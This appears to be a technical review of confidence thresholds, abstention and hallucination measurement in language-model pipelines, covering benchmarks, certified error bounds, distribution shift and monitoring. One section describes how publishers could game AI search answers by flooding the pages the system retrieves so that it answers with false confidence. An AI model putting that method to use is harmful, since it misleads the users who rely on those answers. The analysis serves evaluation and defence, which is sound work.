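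The test does affect a prominent ranking. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%. These weights seem to favour guessing, but the hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model fails to get right, so each wrong answer raises it more than the weights suggest. If A is the model's accuracy and H its hallucination rate, one more answer improves the Index only when

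p > 1/(2(1 − A) + 1 − H).

The confidence threshold is 1/(1.04 + 0.96), or 50%, for a model with Argon's results, and about 84% for one with Opus 5.5's. A model can therefore gain by abstaining, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's rise in an earlier version of the Index partly to fewer hallucinations. But most of the other tests in the Index, such as HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult questions, still give credit only for success.

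Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. According to Fortune (2026), archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra show that the model's reported hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% on the day of release. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance. The change shows how much a published rate can depend on choices that readers can't see, though it isn't evidence of gaming. The independent test, which used a different measure, put the same model at 51%.

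### What abstention training changes

A developer can also build the penalty for wrong answers into training. TruthRL, which trains models to abstain, does this with k = 1, so its confidence threshold is 50%. Such incentives don't always change models' behavior, though. When Zhang and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5, the threshold should have moved from 25% to 75%, but coverage, the share of questions answered, barely changed.

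TruthRL did reduce errors, mainly because the models gave better answers. To separate this effect from better choices about when to abstain, Zhang and colleagues include another term in their identity for selective risk:

selective risk = r₀/c − a − ((1 − c)/c) × g

Here a is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. As before, r₀ is the original error rate, c is coverage and g is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong.

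The average value of a was about 5 percentage points. TruthRL had a g of 84.3%, compared with 84.6% for an untrained model with a threshold on semantic entropy, so training had not made the models better at choosing what to withhold. TruthRL's mean selective risk was 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for the untrained model at the same coverage. Two other abstention-training methods, R-Tuning and UCPO, had higher mean risk than a simple threshold on the untrained model.

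The models were small, and larger ones may behave differently. The results still give buyers reason to be careful when a developer presents a lower hallucination rate as better self-knowledge, because the model may have learned more facts or may just answer less often.

Training for accuracy alone can also weaken the signals that a threshold relies on. In this study it raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but for Llama 3.1 it often made token probabilities, self-checks and semantic entropy much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Probes were less affected because the researchers refitted them to the retrained model. An operator who sees only that accuracy rose after an update could keep using a threshold on a signal that has become less reliable.

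Terven and colleagues tried to teach the open model Qwen3-14B to respond to a threshold stated in the prompt. Reinforcement learning brought no consistent gains, although they trained on only 504 questions. On trivia questions, a separate selector trained to judge the model's answers did better than a calibrated threshold on the model's own confidence. It raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the selector scored worse than a system that never answered.

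### Operators who gain from automation

An operator usually saves money on every case that no person has to review. A scoring rule can encourage honest confidence scores, but a separate reward for automation can undo it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If the operator believes that an answer has probability p of being right but reports q, the expected score is

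p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report q, and it is smallest when q equals the true belief p. If p is 0.6, an honest report gives an expected score of 0.24. Reporting 0.8 gives 0.28, which is worse by 0.04.

Now suppose the operator also earns a bonus for each case that passes a threshold of 0.80. The false report then benefits the operator if the bonus is more than 0.04 on the same scale. More generally, a bonus of B makes it worthwhile to raise every score between 0.80 − √B and 0.80 up to the threshold. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so it is very small for small exaggerations, and a bonus of just 0.01 lowers the effective threshold from 0.80 to 0.70.

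In an invented set of 1,000 cases, the operator believes that 500 answers have a 90% chance of being right, 200 have a 60% chance and 300 have a 40% chance. If the operator reports these probabilities honestly, the pipeline releases only the first 500 answers, with about 50 errors. If a bonus slightly above 0.04 leads the operator to report 0.80 for the next 200, coverage rises from 50% to 70% and selective risk from 10% to about 19%, even though the threshold hasn't changed.

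Few operators' contracts are likely to mention the Brier score, but savings on reviewers or a fee for each automated case would act like the bonus. An operator can also gain by counting only its own losses, without falsifying any score. For example, an insurer might use software to reject claims. If a review costs $20 and a wrongful rejection costs the patient $2,000, Chow's rule puts the threshold for automatic rejection at 1 − 20/2,000, or 0.99. If the insurer bears the $2,000 cost only when a patient appeals, and one in 20 does, its expected loss per wrongful rejection is $100 and its threshold falls to 0.80. This ignores the money the insurer keeps when a patient doesn't appeal, which would lower the threshold further.

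Similar incentives could arise in medical coding, where software assigns the codes that determine what a hospital is paid. A hospital loses money on a missed diagnosis but may profit from an unjustified one that nobody questions, so it has a reason to accept doubtful codes that raise the bill and review those that lower it. In content moderation, a platform that faces penalties for leaving up prohibited posts may remove doubtful ones automatically, because mistaken removals mostly harm the users who posted them.

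The insurance, coding and moderation examples are inferences from who bears the consequences of which errors, not accounts of what any company has done. Litigants can choose a cut-off after seeing the results, and Doctronic can tune its software to approve more renewals, but having the opportunity doesn't prove abuse. Stronger evidence would be a record showing that an operator lowered a threshold or rescaled a score, together with a higher error rate among the cases that newly passed.

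### Publishers and other outsiders

People outside a pipeline can't change its threshold, but they often supply its inputs. Publishers already pay for advice on getting their pages cited in AI answers, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. Much of it may be harmless, because a page that states a fact more clearly can make an answer both more confident and more likely to be right. It becomes gaming when a page raises the system's confidence without making the answer more accurate.

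Google hasn't disclosed how it measures confidence in its AI answers, so outsiders can't tell how easily publishers could influence that measure. A measure based on how many pages give the same answer would be vulnerable to anyone able to publish many pages. Combining several signals might not help much if they all depend on the same search results. If a model answers five times from the same misleading pages, its answers may well match, and a separate grader given those pages may also approve the answers. Checking the answer against a source that the publisher can't edit would be safer, but not every question has such a source.

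A company can benefit from an AI answer that recommends its product even if nobody visits its website. People rarely click the sources that an AI Overview cites, so website visits probably aren't the main reason to game these answers. Others may prefer that the model have low confidence. A company with a poor safety record might prefer that a search engine show no summary of that record, and someone who wants to slow down a moderation team could try to fill its queue with doubtful cases. The operator would then have to hire more reviewers, accept delays or lower the threshold.

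The people a pipeline serves can also shape its input. Penda's clinicians may have learned to word their notes to avoid red alerts. A patient who wants a prescription renewed quickly has a reason not to mention a symptom that would send the request to a physician.

### Remedies and their costs

Kalai and colleagues propose test instructions that tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula). Evaluators can repeat the test at several thresholds and check whether the model answers fewer questions, and gets a larger share of them right, as t rises. This takes more computing time, and someone still has to choose the thresholds.

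Kalai and colleagues want wrong answers to be penalized in mainstream tests, including SWE-bench, which measures whether a model can fix software. But Artificial Analysis considers penalties most important for factual knowledge and points out that a failed attempt at writing code can still be useful. That seems right where a programmer or an automatic check will catch the failure, but less so where an agent deploys its own code.

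Keeping a test's questions private makes it harder to train a model for that test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. AA-Omniscience has both public and private questions. Artificial Analysis compared the scores of 86 models on the two sets and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that developers trained their models on the public questions.

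Operators can commit to a threshold before they see the results and record every later change. This keeps them from choosing a threshold afterward because it gives the results they want, but it wouldn't have stopped the exaggerated scores in the Brier example, where the threshold stayed at 0.80. The operator would also have to fix in advance the method that produces the score, including the wording of any prompt. However, models and cases change for legitimate reasons, and a threshold that nobody may adjust can become too strict or too lax.

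Audits of accepted cases can detect exaggerated scores. A random sample may contain few of them, so auditors can add a second sample from just above the threshold, where exaggeration carries the smallest scoring penalty. In the Brier example, about 20 of 50 answers with a reported confidence of 0.80 would be wrong, instead of the expected 10. If the scores were well calibrated and reported honestly, a result that bad would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 audits. The auditors need to be independent of the operator and have access to the facts of each case, which makes every check more expensive than an ordinary review.

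Publishing coverage alongside selective risk takes little extra work, because the operator already needs both figures to choose a threshold sensibly. It would expose a developer who reduces errors only by having the model answer fewer cases, but not an operator who improves the average by including easy cases. To expose the latter, the operator has to report both figures for each type of case, and the rates for rare types will be unreliable until enough cases accumulate. In the contract example, the 60 hard cases would then be reported separately, with an error rate of 20%.

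## Whether confidence scores hold up on new cases

A confidence threshold can also fail without anyone gaming it. Developers choose it using cases with known answers and then apply it to later cases, when conditions may have changed. The cases may differ, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner. Hard cases may become more common, even if the model does as well as before on each kind of case. The provider may replace the model while the operator keeps the old threshold. Users may change what they send to the system or how carefully they check its output.

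### A different share of hard cases

Suppose that 5% of the answers a system accepts on easy cases are wrong, compared with 30% of those it accepts on hard cases. If 80% of the accepted cases are easy, the overall error rate is

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 30% = 10%.

If only half are easy, the error rate is 17.5%. The model, the score and the threshold are all the same as before.

An operator may be able to notice a shift toward harder cases without checking any answers, because coverage, the share of cases that pass the confidence threshold, can fall. Suppose 90% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones pass. If easy cases fall from two-thirds of arrivals to one-third, the share of accepted cases that are easy falls from 80% to 50%. Coverage drops from 75% to 60%, which is easy to see. But if easy and hard cases pass equally often, coverage stays the same while the error rate rises by three-quarters.

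Calibration can fail in the same way. If every accepted answer has a score of 90%, but 95% of answers to easy cases and 70% of answers to hard ones are right, the scores are calibrated overall at an 80/20 mix of easy and hard cases. At a 50/50 mix, 82.5% of the answers are right, so the scores are overconfident. An operator who can tell easy cases from hard ones could measure errors separately for each and predict the effect of a new mix.

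Users can change the mix of cases a tool receives. People who find that it handles simple questions well may start asking it harder ones. At Penda, clinicians who saw AI Consult's alerts wrote notes that triggered fewer of them, so the tool changed the cases it later assessed. Reviewers may also check less carefully as they come to trust the tool, which raises the pipeline's error rate even if the model's stays the same.

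### How a threshold can carry a guarantee

A developer who finds 18 errors in 600 accepted answers can't promise an error rate of 3%, because the next 600 might contain more. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a way to allow for this chance variation:

1. Run the model on a calibration set of cases with known answers. Record an uncertainty score for each answer and whether it was right.
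2. Fix a list of K candidate thresholds before looking at those results.
3. For each candidate, count the n answers that pass and the k errors among them.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. The simplest one is k/n + √(ln(1/γ)/(2n)), where γ is the accepted chance that the true rate is higher than the bound. An exact bound based on the binomial distribution is often tighter.
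5. Choose the threshold that accepts the most cases while its bound stays within the tolerated error rate. If no candidate qualifies, don't certify any threshold.

When many candidate thresholds are tested, one may look good by luck. Dong and Shinnou therefore set γ to δ/K, where K is the number of candidates and δ is the accepted chance that the whole procedure fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure either certifies no threshold or certifies one whose true error rate is within the tolerance.

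With 18 errors in 600 answers, a δ of 5% and only one candidate threshold, the simple bound is 8.0% and the exact bound is about 4.4%. With ten candidates, the bounds rise to 9.6% and about 5.3%. A developer who tolerates 5% errors could therefore use the exact bound to certify this threshold if it was the only candidate, but not if it was one of ten.

The bound in step 4 assumes that the calibration answers are random draws from the same population as the answers the system will accept in use. Dong and Shinnou state that calibration and future cases must have the same distribution and that the model must stay fixed. New kinds of cases, a different mix of cases or a new model version can each break this assumption. The calculation can't detect such a change because it uses only the old data. In the earlier example, a developer could correctly certify an error rate below 12% at the 80/20 mix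 and then get 17.5% at the 50/50 mix.

Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven open models and two sets of general-knowledge questions, randomly splitting each set into calibration and test halves 100 times. Random splitting makes the assumption true. On one set, with a 10% tolerance and the exact bound, Qwen2.5-14B answered 87% of questions and got 9.2% of those wrong, compared with 16.8% when it answered everything. Vicuna-13B, which was wrong on 35% of all questions, could answer only 13% of them.

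With a 5% tolerance, the method found no threshold for Vicuna-13B in 86 of the 100 splits. In the other 14, the average error rate was 5.5%, possibly because the calibration half looked unusually good by chance in those splits. The experiments also used δ instead of δ/K for each threshold. That shortcut normally requires testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure, but the published algorithm tests them all. The tests therefore don't exactly match the procedure Dong and Shinnou proved valid.

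### Radiology and pathology questions

A guarantee of this kind requires labelled cases from the place where the system will run. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) measured how many answers can be certified using such labels. It tested nine kinds of confidence score on five general-purpose open models that answer questions about images. Four of the scores came from probes trained on questions about everyday photographs, so using them on medical images tested whether they transfer.

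The first version of the paper, *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy*, reported that a well-calibrated score could handle about a third of radiology cases at a 20% tolerated error rate, but almost no pathology cases. The current version counts only answers that pass a certified threshold, and its results for scores without local training are lower. The table gives coverage for the five models together at the 20% tolerance. The last row is calculated from the models' accuracy and shows the coverage of a perfect score, which would accept every right answer and then add wrong ones until they made up 20% of the accepted answers.

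| | Radiology | Pathology |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the models | 60.9% | 39.5% |
| Coverage with the best existing score | 11.5% | 0% |
| Coverage with a probe retrained on local cases | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| Coverage with a perfect score | About 76% | About 49% |

The models' weak knowledge of pathology explains only part of the result. They answered about 40% of the pathology questions correctly, but the existing confidence scores didn't separate those answers from the wrong ones reliably enough to certify any of them.

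The researchers used 1,000 labelled radiology questions or 2,500 labelled pathology questions for the retrained probe, half to train it and half to certify the threshold. Retraining isn't always the best use of labels. With 500 labelled radiology questions, one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reached 48.7% coverage when the researchers used all the labels to certify the threshold and 5.1% when they used half for retraining.

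Results also varied widely between models, which the combined figures don't show. On radiology, the researchers could use the best existing score to certify 48% to 55% of answers for each of the three most accurate models. But they mostly could not meet stricter limits, and with a 5% tolerance they could not certify a threshold for any model on any of the three image collections.

Thresholds chosen without a statistical bound often failed to keep the test error rate at or below 20%, even though the calibration and test questions came from the same collection. When the researchers chose a threshold because its observed error rate on the calibration questions was at most 20%, the test error rate exceeded 20% in 14 of 36 cases. With thresholds certified by a statistical bound, it did so in 1 of 20. With a fixed cut-off of 0.8, which needs no labels, it did so in 12 of the 28 cases where the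 cut-off accepted any answers.

Counting related answers as independent evidence can also invalidate a guarantee. Each question had answers from five models, which tended to make mistakes on the same questions. If the researchers had treated all the answers as independent, they would have certified 26.9% coverage for one probe, compared with 6.0% when they counted each question once. The looser threshold then failed to stay within its 20% limit on the test questions. A hospital could make the same mistake by counting several scans from one patient as independent cases.

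A hospital can't use these percentages to estimate how much work it could safely automate, because a language model, not clinicians, judged which answers were correct, and many of the same images appeared in both the calibration and test halves. When the researchers adjusted for the repeated images, coverage with the retrained probe on radiology fell from 37.6% to 30.6%, and no answers could be certified using the existing scores. They also warn that a change of scanner, case mix or question style would void the certificate, so the hospital would have to label new cases and certify again.

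Some scores may transfer badly because they reflect which kinds of question a model usually gets right. A simple classifier given only the text of the radiology questions had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the best existing probe, which used the model's internal activations. When the researchers replaced medical images with unrelated photographs, some answers stayed the same, which suggests that the model had not relied on the image. None of the trained probes gave those answers lower confidence. Such a probe might also miss a blurred or mismatched scan. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* reports that four medical image models gave confident wrong answers when given corrupted images or text, or an image paired with the wrong text.

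### Changing the options and the specialty

A system may also abstain less often when only the wording changes. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. They varied the number of wrong options and, in some tests, replaced the right answer with an option to abstain. On difficult published cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 abstained about half the time when that option was "None of the Above", 25% of the time when it was "I don't know", and 20% when it was "I need assistance". The phrases differ slightly in meaning, but all the other options were wrong in every version.

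Adding more wrong options also reduced abstention. For GPT-5.2, abstention fell three to four times as fast as accuracy fell on questions that included the right answer. A model that does well on a short list of options may therefore become much less cautious when a real case has many possible diagnoses.

These tests measured the models' own choice to abstain, not a confidence score with an external threshold, and they gave the models a list of options that clinicians don't have with real patients. The results still give operators a reason to treat the prompt's wording as part of the system they tuned. Changing "None of the Above" to "I don't know" can change both coverage and selective risk, even with the same model and patients.

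*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 older models on 655 exam questions from five specialties and two rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965 questions. The models' average stated confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Llama 3 70B had the largest gap, at 5.9 points, and GPT-4o's was 5.4 points.

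GPT-4o was right on 84.4% of psychiatry questions and 70.9% of internal medicine questions. Because its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, about 16% of the answers that passed a given threshold could be wrong in psychiatry, and about 29% in internal medicine. These error rates are inferred from the results, since the study didn't tune a threshold in one specialty and test it in another.

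### A selector that works on new images

Researchers have long tried to build confidence scores that work on unfamiliar questions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kamath, Jia and Liang, which showed that a separate calibrator trained on a model's errors improved selective question answering in new domains.

*SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) reports a more recent success. The answering model has to zoom in on the parts of an image that support its answer. A small second model, the selector, then scores whether the answer is right, whether the model looked in the right place, and whether the answer fits what is there. The researchers trained the selector only on answers from a small open model, then applied it unchanged to answers from OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The five test benchmarks also differed from the training data.

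The selector transferred well to both. At the error limits the researchers highlight, it allowed higher coverage than a similar selector trained only to predict correctness, for all three answering models on all five benchmarks. The gains varied. On a test of small details in photographs, coverage for Gemini 3 Pro rose from 41% to 95% at a 5% error limit. On VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, coverage was only 8% even at a 20% limit.

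These figures show that the selector still ranks answers usefully on new cases, but they don't show that an old threshold still works. Coverage at a given error limit depends on finding the right threshold for each benchmark, and a deployer needs labelled cases to do that. In a separate test, Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose a threshold on held-out questions from one of the training sources and applied it unchanged to o3's answers on the new benchmarks. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and abstaining scored 0. The table gives points per 100 questions on four of the benchmarks. The scores for answering every question are calculated from o3's published accuracy.

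| Benchmark | Answer everything | Use the old threshold |
|---|---|---|
| HR-Bench-8k (detailed photographs) | 46 | 18 |
| AdVQA (questions written to fool models) | 17 | 14 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (diagrams, tables and aerial images) | −24 | 7 |
| VizWiz | −59 | 6 |

The old threshold averaged 12.2 points across all five benchmarks, compared with about 7.5 for answering everything and 6.6 for the simpler selector. It prevented heavy losses where o3 was often wrong, but it withheld far too many right answers where o3 was usually right. The ranking transferred much better than the threshold, so a deployer could reuse such a selector but should choose a new threshold on local cases.

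### Qualifying the whole pipeline

Certifying the accepted answers leaves out the cases that go to people. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a procedure, called READY, for testing a model and its reviewers together. If c is coverage, a is the accuracy of accepted answers and h is the share of escalated cases that reviewers get right, the reliability of the pipeline is

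R = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

An organisation first sets a target for R. It runs the model on representative cases and uses half of them to choose the cheapest threshold that meets the target with a safety margin. It then freezes that threshold. The pipeline qualifies only if a lower confidence bound on R, calculated from the other half, also meets the target.

The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, tried this with 16 systems on 750 clinical audit cases. Each system searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient had a kidney injury after a CT scan, and reported its confidence in the answer. The researchers aimed for 76% reliability, with a safety margin of 5 points. The table shows five of the systems, with accuracy and AUROC measured on the half of the cases used to choose the threshold.

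| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC of stated confidence | Cases sent to review | Lowest reviewer accuracy that still qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 21.3% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.1% | 0.64 | 32.5% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 0.65 | 41.6% | 89% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence scores were less effective at separating right answers from wrong ones. GLM-5.2's threshold seemed good enough, with an estimated reliability of 76.2% and only 10.9% of cases reviewed, but it failed the held-out test because the lower bound on its reliability, 72.5%, was too low. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with the safety margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without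 it.

Nobody reviewed the escalated cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, so no threshold in the study could raise reliability above 90%. To show how much the results depend on this assumption, they report the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each pipeline would still qualify.

That figure allows an estimate of the effect of automation bias. Suppose reviewers accept all of the model's right answers and half of its wrong ones. If each model was equally accurate on both halves of the cases, reviewers would be right on about 73% of Sonnet 5's escalated cases and 83% of GPT-5.6 Luna's. Sonnet 5 would still qualify because the reviewer accuracy required for it is only 68%, but Luna would not because the requirement is 89%. An organisation should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases, where they may do worse than on ordinary ones.

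READY also sets out when to repeat the test. If only the target, the costs or the assumption about reviewers changes, the organisation can recalculate from saved results. If the model, its tools or the population of cases changes materially, it has to rerun the system and requalify it. The study used a random split of cases, so it doesn't show how long a qualification lasts in use.

### A new model behind the same threshold

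The READY results show why a threshold shouldn't be reused for a new model. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values across the 750 cases, while GPT-5.4 mini used 36. Some Gemini models gave 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. A 95% cut-off would therefore mean something quite different for each model.

A newer model can also need more review. Even with a threshold chosen for each model, GPT-5.6 Sol needed 32.5% of cases reviewed to reach the target, compared with 21.3% for GPT-5.5. An operator who upgraded but kept the old threshold would not have known the new error rate without testing.

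*RADE* (2026) proposes checking each update by running the old and new versions on the same stored requests and calculating the share whose outcome changes, for example from escalation to an answer. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 30 that went to a person now get an answer and 30 that got an answer now go to a person. Coverage is unchanged, but the check gives 6% and identifies 60 cases to inspect. The check can't detect when a right answer has become wrong, so the operator also has to grade the answers. *RADE* recommends adding a fresh set of unfamiliar cases, since the stored ones may no longer resemble current use.

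### Few studies follow a score through live use

All the results above come from benchmarks or stored records. Very few studies seem to follow a language model's confidence score in live use, whether across sites, over time or through an update. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* cites a review in which only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient data, and few examined calibration or deployment.

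That study did use real records, from two groups of emergency department visits that automated rules had flagged for possible missed diagnoses. The models performed differently in the two groups. Models with similar discrimination also made different yes-or-no decisions about the same cases, which is further evidence that each model needs its own threshold. But the study examined past visits, not a deployed system.

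*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* followed a chatbot that gives information about Parkinson's disease for its first 129 days of public use. Staff reviewed conversations that had been flagged or had received negative feedback. A check of 100 conversations found a miss rate of 4%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 10%. The researchers say that this doesn't establish stable performance over time or across updates to the chatbot's sources. At the first maintenance after the study, the operators replaced two of the chatbot's components, including one of its language models, so the results describe an earlier version of the system.

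Penda's deployment in Nairobi and Doctronic's in Utah have produced much more data from real use, but neither organization has published how a confidence score performed over time. Penda tracked alerts that reflect severity, and Doctronic has published rates of escalation and agreement. A useful study would record every score, coverage, and the model and prompt versions. It would also have independent reviewers grade a random sample of accepted answers each month at several sites.

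### Monitoring after deployment

Operators can easily track coverage and average confidence every day. A sudden change in either suggests that the cases or the model have changed. Neither measure is enough, because calibration can deteriorate while accuracy stays stable, as *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) points out in a review of medical AI. Errors can also rise without a change in the scores, and to detect that, someone has to check a random sample of accepted answers.

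Suppose an operator checks 200 accepted answers a week and raises an alarm if 28 or more are wrong. If the true error rate rises from 10% to 17.5%, as in the case-mix example, a single check will catch the rise about nine times in ten. If the rate stays at 10%, it will raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. But over 52 weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 90%, and staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore them.

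*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes this problem and offers a test that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long the monitoring lasts. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) presents a method that adds up evidence of miscalibration over time and signals when the total passes a limit, so it eventually detects a small but lasting change. The paper applies it to image classification, and neither method is specific to language models.

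After an alarm, the operator has to decide what to repair. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies predictive models in general, compares doing nothing, recalibrating the scores, retraining the model, and doing both. It assumes that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration. Recalibration can't restore a score's lost ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and a hospital or law firm that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it. If the score loses that ability, the organization would have to find a better score, change models or send more cases to people.

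Each repair requires newly labelled cases, and in medicine the right answer may not be known for weeks. Until then, the operator can send every case of the affected kind to human reviewers, if there are enough of them to handle the cases carefully.
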